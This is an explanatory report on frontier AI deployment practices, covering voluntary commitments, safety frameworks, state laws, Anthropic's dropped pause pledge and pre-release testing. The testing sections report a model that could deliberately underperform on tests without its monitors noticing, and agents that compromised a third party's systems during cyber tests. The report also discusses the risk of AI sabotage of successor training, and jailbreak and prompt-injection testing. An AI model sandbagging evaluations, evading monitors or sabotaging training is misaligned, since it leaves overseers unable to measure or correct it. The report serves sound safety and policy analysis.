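# Deploying Frontier AI Models: Best Practices and the Enforcement of Company Commitments

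## What deploying a frontier model involves and what companies have promised

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Deploying one means putting it to use, whether the users are the general public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, both build and deploy frontier models. Since 2022, they and others have publicly promised to test these models before release, protect them against theft and misuse, and publish what they find. No statute required most of this when the companies promised it, but some statutes now do.

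There is no single agreed definition of a "frontier" model. Companies that signed a set of commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul defined it by ability. Their commitments cover highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company can calculate that number before it starts training, whereas people can disagree about whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Because a fixed threshold can become outdated, the law requires a state department to recommend every year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition.

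SB 53 defines "deploy" more narrowly than ordinary usage does. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This definition does not cover internal deployment, the use of a model within the company that built it, but the law separately requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

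### From finished training to public use

Suppose a company has just finished training a model, which we'll call Marlow. Training has produced a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For now, the weights are stored on the company's own servers.

The company's engineers will want to use Marlow right away, for instance to write code. The first deployment decision is whether to let them, and it comes before anyone outside the company has seen the model. The decision matters because a model used inside a company could get around the controls meant to oversee it, a danger that SB 53 explicitly names.

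Next the company has to find out what Marlow can do. Its staff run evaluations, which are set tasks with scored results. Staff and outside experts also carry out red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. To decide how to respond to the results, the company needs a safety framework, a published document that sets out the dangers it tests for, the results that trigger action and the action that follows. The trigger is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stated safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the research non-profit METR, quotes many of these thresholds. One, from version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear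 weapons.

If Marlow comes close to that line, the company might train it to refuse certain requests, put a filter between the model and its users, and guard the weights more tightly against theft. It then tests Marlow again with these safeguards in place, because a filter that red-teamers can defeat in an afternoon lowers the risk very little. If none of the safeguards works well enough, the company has to decide whether to hold Marlow back.

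A company that decides to deploy a model must choose who gets access. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* distinguishes several kinds of release. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. With restricted access, customers send requests to a model on servers the company controls. With open access, anyone can download the weights. Open release is practically irreversible, because the developer cannot switch off systems that other people have built with the downloaded weights. A company can also move through these kinds of release in stages, running checks at each step before it admits a larger group.

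On or before release day, the company publishes a system card, a report that describes the model's abilities, tests, limits and safeguards. It then monitors for accounts that misuse Marlow and for faults that testing missed. In California, SB 53 requires it to report the most serious events, called critical safety incidents, to the state. Depending on what it finds, the company may add a filter, close some accounts, go back to an earlier version or withdraw the model. A large update should send the company back to the testing stage. Partnership on AI recommends going through the guidance again whenever an update greatly expands what a model can do.

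The company makes all of these decisions itself and holds nearly all the evidence behind them. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company tells them, so what it has promised matters a good deal.

### The promises of 2022 to 2024

On 2 June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared, the language model developers Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued joint recommendations, published in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They said a provider should publish usage rules that prohibit material harm such as spam and fraud, and build the means to enforce them, such as rate limits, content filters and monitoring for unusual activity. It should also evaluate its models, document their known weaknesses, consult widely, disclose what it learns about misuse and treat the people who review model outputs decently. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supporting statements.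 The three companies called the practices preliminary and based them on experience with models that customers use through a hosted interface. Much of the list has lasted well, but it set no threshold and specified no evaluation result that would stop a release.

The promises became more formal in July 2023, when the US government secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two commitments concern safety: companies would have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and to self-replication, and they would work towards sharing information on dangers with one another and with governments. Two concern security, namely protecting unreleased weights and rewarding outsiders who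 report flaws. The remaining four come under the heading of trust. Companies would

- give users a way to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated;
- publish a report on each significant public release, including the safety evaluations;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

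Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (PYMNTS, *Apple Signs Biden Administration’s Commitment for AI Safety*, 2024), while xAI never signed.

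These commitments were narrow in scope. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any model yet released by any company. Read literally, this wording allowed a company to release a new flagship model without red-teaming it if a competitor had already released a more powerful one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that for the September signatories, the commitments instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The promise to red-team also applied only to major public releases, not to internal deployment. The companies promised to test their models, but none of the eight commitments required them to hold back a model that tested badly. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

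Later in 2023, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academic and civil-society groups, released its deployment guidance, which is advice to any provider and not a pledge by named companies. A provider picks a type of model and a type of release and gets a list of practices for that combination, divided into a suggested minimum and further recommendations. The guidance is closer to a working procedure than the White House text because it follows a model from research through release to monitoring and has providers decide in advance when a model should not be released. Partnership on AI (2024) includes "responsible iteration", meaning internal testing and limited outside releases, in its checklist for frontier models with restricted access, and describes it as an emerging and less-explored guardrail.

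What was missing, a result that stops a release, came from separate work on safety frameworks. METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind dates from that September. In October the UK government, about to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recounts. The first of the nine processes it describes is to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

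At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do roughly that. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Inflection, IBM and Cohere. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. All sixteen promised to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They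 also promised to assign responsibility and resources internally, and to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

This went well beyond the White House text but left much to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". It may change its approach later if it says so publicly and gives reasons, and it may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

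01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by early 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's count was still twelve in December 2025. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and only nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA stated no such conditions, although halting was the signatories' most striking promise.

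### From promises to law

Companies invented the safety framework, and lawmakers have since made it compulsory for the largest developers. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. Providers of the most advanced models can meet their duties by following the safety chapter of a code of practice. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

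California followed on 29 September 2025 with SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group on alternatives. In the statute, the legislature reasoned that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Large developers must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

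New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, 2026). Illinois enacted the third such law in July 2026, and it is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

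Frontier companies are still making voluntary pledges, but the subject of those pledges has changed. They endorsed another set at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) argues that the international agenda had by then shifted from safety towards the spread and use of AI.

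### Practice, compliance and enforcement

Disputes about these promises tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the practice would lower the risk if a company followed it, whether the company did follow it, and what happens if it did not.

Suppose Marlow's developer had promised outside experts a week with the model before release. Giving them the full week would keep the promise, though a week may be too short to find anything serious, while giving them only three days would break it even if three days happened to be enough. What outsiders could do about a broken promise depends on whether it was required by statute, written into a contract or only made in a blog post.

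Published assessments usually answer only one of these questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents of twelve developers, so it addresses whether the practice is good on paper. Wang and colleagues assessed compliance with the White House commitments and reported an average score of 53%. They counted only public evidence, so a company that kept a promise without saying so got no credit. The Illinois audits will also assess compliance, since they are to confirm that companies meet their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, which gives companies some reason to promise less.

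Enforcement can be missing even where the other two answers are clear. At Bletchley in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Because the agreement was voluntary, the institute could not compel them. Legal duties can also apply before a regulator has the power to enforce them. The European duties under the AI Act applied from 2025, but for the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

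## Standing rules or a fresh decision for each release

Suppose the tests on Marlow are complete. The company's managers could now decide whether to release the model by weighing what it can do, how well its safeguards work, what customers want and what competitors are about to release. Or they could follow rules they wrote a year earlier, which specify the safeguards that each test result requires and the results that stop a release. Safety frameworks are attempts to decide by rule. Every framework still requires some judgment, since somebody has to decide whether a result meets a threshold, but companies differ considerably in how much they leave to judgment.

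### The parts of a safety framework

A framework starts with a list of dangers, and no test result can trigger a response to a danger that isn't on the list. When METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, the most common entries were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also lists harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Meta lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

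OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. These descriptions closely match the real danger, but people can disagree about whether a model fits them. xAI relies more on numbers. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which tracks such policies. xAI later released a model that scored 49%, just under the limit. A score is easier to check than a description, but a company can also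 aim for a passing score.

Both kinds of threshold depend on testing. If testers do not try hard to draw out what a model can do, a dangerous model may look harmless. Only seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison commit to testing for a model's full capability, and nine state when or how often they will test.

Crossing a threshold should lead to safeguards. Every framework except Naver's covers the security of the model's weights. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards", which leaves the choice of safeguards for later.

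If the safeguards are not ready, a framework may call for halting development or deployment. Eight companies stated conditions for halting development, including Magic and NVIDIA, which had none for halting deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI stated conditions for halting deployment but not development, so they could keep training a model they considered too dangerous to release.

A framework also has to specify who decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve a report on the risks, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is marginal risk, the argument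 that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

Some frameworks contain exceptions. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, a footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. A company can also interpret its own rule in a way that comes close to waiving it. One week after xAI published its limit on lying, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. No independent body settles such disputes before a model is released.

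All twelve companies say how they will update their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It doesn't need outside consent or have to give advance notice. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions, five of them since February.

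### Why decide in advance

The main argument for standing rules is that managers can set them before they are under pressure to release. By the time Marlow is ready, the company has spent a great deal of money on it, customers are waiting and a competitor may be weeks from a release. Managers who decide only then how much risk is too much have a strong incentive to set the limit just above the risk Marlow poses. A year earlier, they could not have fitted the limit to Marlow this way, because they did not know how it would score or what a delay would cost.

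A public rule also gives a company more to lose by backing down. Williams and Freund argue that a company that had promised to pause and then released a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Pausing would have given others a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously.

Written rules also let outsiders compare companies and check what they do. METR could compare twelve companies because they had written their policies down. Anthropic (2026), in a review kept in its public log of revisions, checked its own first year under the policy. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The tests counted as late only because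 the policy set a three-month interval. The company judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and later extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing had made the tests worse.

Some evidence suggests that rules change what companies do. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak, that is, to trick into giving forbidden help. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Better protection against jailbreaks meant building filters, running them cheaply in live products, handling complaints about false alarms and getting partner companies to use them too. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks it would not have come together without something very much like the policy. This testimony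 comes from inside the company, but it is more persuasive because Karnofsky led the effort to loosen the policy. Karnofsky remains unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

### Why leave room for judgment

Standing rules go out of date. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company concluded that the level of ability it had first considered did not require those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It has also rewritten its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A list made in advance will also miss dangers. Anthropic did not add a category for sabotage by AI systems with wide access until February 2026. Such systems might, for instance, manipulate how a company trains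 their successors.

Thresholds also depend on testers being able to tell whether a model has crossed them. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

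A company can deal with ambiguity by being cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. This worked because the company could bear the burden of the safeguards, but caution is much harder when a rule requires a halt.

Another objection is that strict rules reward a company for finding no danger. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of its higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to slow down or stop. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

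Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how close these judgments had become. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had mitigated the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a considerably higher one.

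Deciding each release on its merits would not remove this pressure, because managers who want to ship a model will always prefer reassuring results. It would only mean that a bad result no longer triggered a halt automatically. A company could instead keep the automatic halt and have outsiders judge the results, but it would then have to accept a halt that its own leaders thought unwise.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

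Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with a public promise not to train or deploy a model able to cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

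Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the design. The higher thresholds were generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in time without a pause, or something close to one, potentially lasting years. He doubted that pausing alone would help. While the evidence of danger was ambiguous, he expected others to see a pause as a false alarm and some competitors to treat it as an opportunity. The goal was also so far out of reach that it stopped motivating people. Work on ASL-3 had felt urgent because staff could see how to finish it, but preparing for the next level felt abstract.

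He also argues that the old policy was never as strict as many people believed, since Anthropic could always revise it and the policy included exceptions. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself.

Critics answered that people had relied on that impression. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and argued that a promise its maker can change at any time is not a commitment. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. An Anthropic employee had earlier defended such policies in the post *RSPs are pauses done right*, which helps explain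 why readers expected a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the episode as a question of trust and counts the promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous among several that Anthropic abandoned.

Other observers had more mixed views. METR's Chris Painter liked the emphasis on open risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which no single step looks alarming enough to stop at, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They reasoned that Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise openly, and they preferred the last. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They still expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and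 they fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

Both sides agree that Anthropic could rewrite the promise whenever it chose. The record suggests that such a promise has limited force. It led the company to build safeguards that were demanding but manageable, but when its leaders saw a much more burdensome requirement coming, they removed that requirement. Critics had predicted this. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic did at least make the change in public and before a threshold forced it to act, which let outsiders argue about the change on its merits.

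### What the policy requires now

Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI systems that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It will also share the most worrying routes to such weapons with policymakers. It recommends a tougher standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

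Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. A model would count as "highly capable" if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

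Neither promise covers a close race against competitors with weak safeguards. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy and considers it likely enough to prepare for. If it arises, the company may still pause, and since April Anthropic has stated plainly in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing even where no rule requires it. But the company would not break any rule by continuing.

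Other duties replaced the old promise. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments. By April it had met two of these goals, including the launch of a set of unconventional security research projects. A third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for it. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will in effect be judging its own work. The policy is also voluntary, since Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53.

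### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic still chose to delay its next model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models and a 14-day wait before the company uses each new one for research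 on making AI more capable.

The delay to pretraining is a single decision about one model, and no threshold in the published policy triggered it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei referred to a higher standard that the company now required for training the next generation. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the company to decide when it has done enough.

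The pause in releases comes closer to a rule, because it applies to all new frontier models and is meant to end once filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause aims to ensure safety measures keep up with development. Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic releases a model to the public, but they would find it harder to tell whether the filters had improved enough, since the company judges that too.

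Of the three steps, the 14-day wait looks most like a standing rule. It applies to every new frontier model whatever the tests show, so it gives nobody a reason to overlook a danger. Anyone with access to the company's records could check it by comparing two dates. But it cannot hold anything up for more than two weeks, and it may not last, since Anthropic calls it an experiment.

These steps count against the view that only a binding rule can make a company slow down. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not expect any frontier company to pause or slow development significantly on its own because of such a policy. Anthropic then did slow down on its own, though at its leaders' discretion. It is debatable whether six weeks is significant, but Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits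 pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Any immediate commercial damage was therefore hard to see, although one day's trading is weak evidence of how much a year-long pause would harm the business.

A voluntary delay still leaves outsiders dependent on the people in charge. They had no rule that would have helped them predict the delay, and they will have none to invoke if Anthropic faces a similar choice next year and goes ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. Amodei wants legislation that would, among other things, limit the speed of AI development for every company, which would address the worry about pausing alone. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hopes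 "to formalize over time". The company's policy page, *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last updated on 2 December, still listed the July text as the current version.

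## Testing a model before release

Marlow's developer relies on its test results whether it decides by rule or case by case. Testing starts with a list of possible harms and ends with a written decision, and an early mistake can make every later step look more reassuring than it should.

### Choosing harms and tests

Marlow's developer first has to describe each harm precisely enough to test for it. A usable description specifies who the attacker is, what they already know and at what stage the model's help would matter, whereas "helps with biological weapons" is too vague. For its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgment. The company calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical data is scarce, and uses them mainly to decide which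 scenarios matter most.

The main choice at this stage is whom to consult. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends involving subject experts throughout, from designing a test to interpreting its results. Without them, a company may test something related to the harm instead of the harm itself. For example, a model can do well on microbiology exam questions and still be little help to someone stuck on a laboratory procedure.

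Automated benchmarks are easy to run on every version of a model. Exercises led by experts are slower but closer to a real attack. OpenAI used both on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A model meets the company's highest cyber threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the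 threshold.

Even without contamination, a perfect score should concern testers because it doesn't show the upper limit of what the model can do. Small differences in a prompt's wording can also change a score a lot, so the Forum advises testers to ask for the same thing in several ways.

Testers also need a baseline. The Forum suggests that they often measure marginal risk, such as how much more dangerous help a model gives than a web search. This avoids blaming Marlow for information that anyone can find. But if the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can truthfully report that its model adds little risk, even as the total keeps rising.

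### Drawing out the model's full ability

Marlow might fail a task because it isn't capable enough, or because it refused, lacked a tool or ran out of time. Attackers can often get round the last three obstacles, so testers have to remove them first. Google DeepMind gives its models scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI counts refusals in its biology tests as successes to get a cautious upper limit on ability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*.

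Many models also do better when they can use more computing power on each answer. If testers spend at most $10 on computing per task and a customer spends $1,000, the customer may discover abilities the testers missed. If outsiders get much better results from a model soon after release than its developer reported, the developer probably did not try hard enough to find out what the model could do.

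A model could also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them, so the finding doesn't establish how often Astra would do so unprompted. Still, a low score is weaker evidence when it comes from a model with this ability than from one without it.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself dangerous. During one of OpenAI's cyber tests, AI agents compromised a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests. Marlow's testers therefore need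 to check that their test environment is sealed off before they encourage the model to attack anything.

### Leaving a margin

Even careful testers miss things, and users may find better techniques after release. A company can allow for this by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In 2023 the UK government suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds for this purpose. It also wanted thresholds to be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

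Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level as a buffer. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This forecast about the pace of progress is wrong if a single new model crosses the whole gap between the two levels.

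How a company responds to an alert matters as much as where it sets the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google tested the successor further and concluded that it was still below the critical level. Since April 2026, Google's response to an alert may include moving the threshold, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company that moved it after every alert would soon have no margin left.

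### Testing the safeguards

The developer then has to test Marlow's safeguards both with and without the outer layers. If testers attack only the finished product, with its filter switched on, they may learn that the attacks fail but not whether the filter or the model's own training stopped them. This matters because only the training would stand in the way of someone who stole the weights. Testing the bare model alone is not enough either, because customers never use it without the outer layers.

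OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of test in which OpenAI attacked Astra without its production filters. One used a fixed set of jailbreaks. A fixed set is useful for checking that a model still resists known jailbreaks, but a company can train a model to pass it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training. It had also designed the set to defeat earlier models, so those models' low scores are weak evidence of how much safer Astra is.

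In the other test, the attackers read the model's replies and changed tactics. OpenAI gave them a limited number of attempts, and the model passed only if it withstood every one. This is much closer to what a persistent attacker does, and scores fall as that number grows.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

If red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to defeat Marlow's filter and all of them fail, the true success rate may be zero, but the test doesn't prove it.

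If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, this is about 5%, so the testers can rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. More generally, when every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

A 1% success rate would mean about 10,000 successes in a million similar attempts. To lower the upper limit on that rate to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts with no successes.

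The calculation assumes that

- the attempts are independent;
- each has the same chance of success;
- the attempts resemble those the filter will face in use;
- the graders notice every success.

The assumption that attempts are independent is often the first to fail. If the red-teamers tried thirty wordings of each of ten ideas, they might have learned little more from those 300 attempts than from ten. When ten independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is still about 26%.

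A determined attacker deliberately violates the assumptions behind the 1% limit. The attacker learns from each refusal, drops what fails and looks for something the testers never tried, rather than picking attacks at random from their list. Once a method works, the attacker can repeat it and share it, and the success rate may be close to 100% for everyone who knows it. The 1% limit is a reasonable guide to accidental failures among ordinary users if the test resembles ordinary use. Against skilled attackers, a few weeks of testing by people who are good at breaking filters is more useful than another thousand routine attempts.

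Even a very low failure rate can be too high when an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Outside testers and the decision

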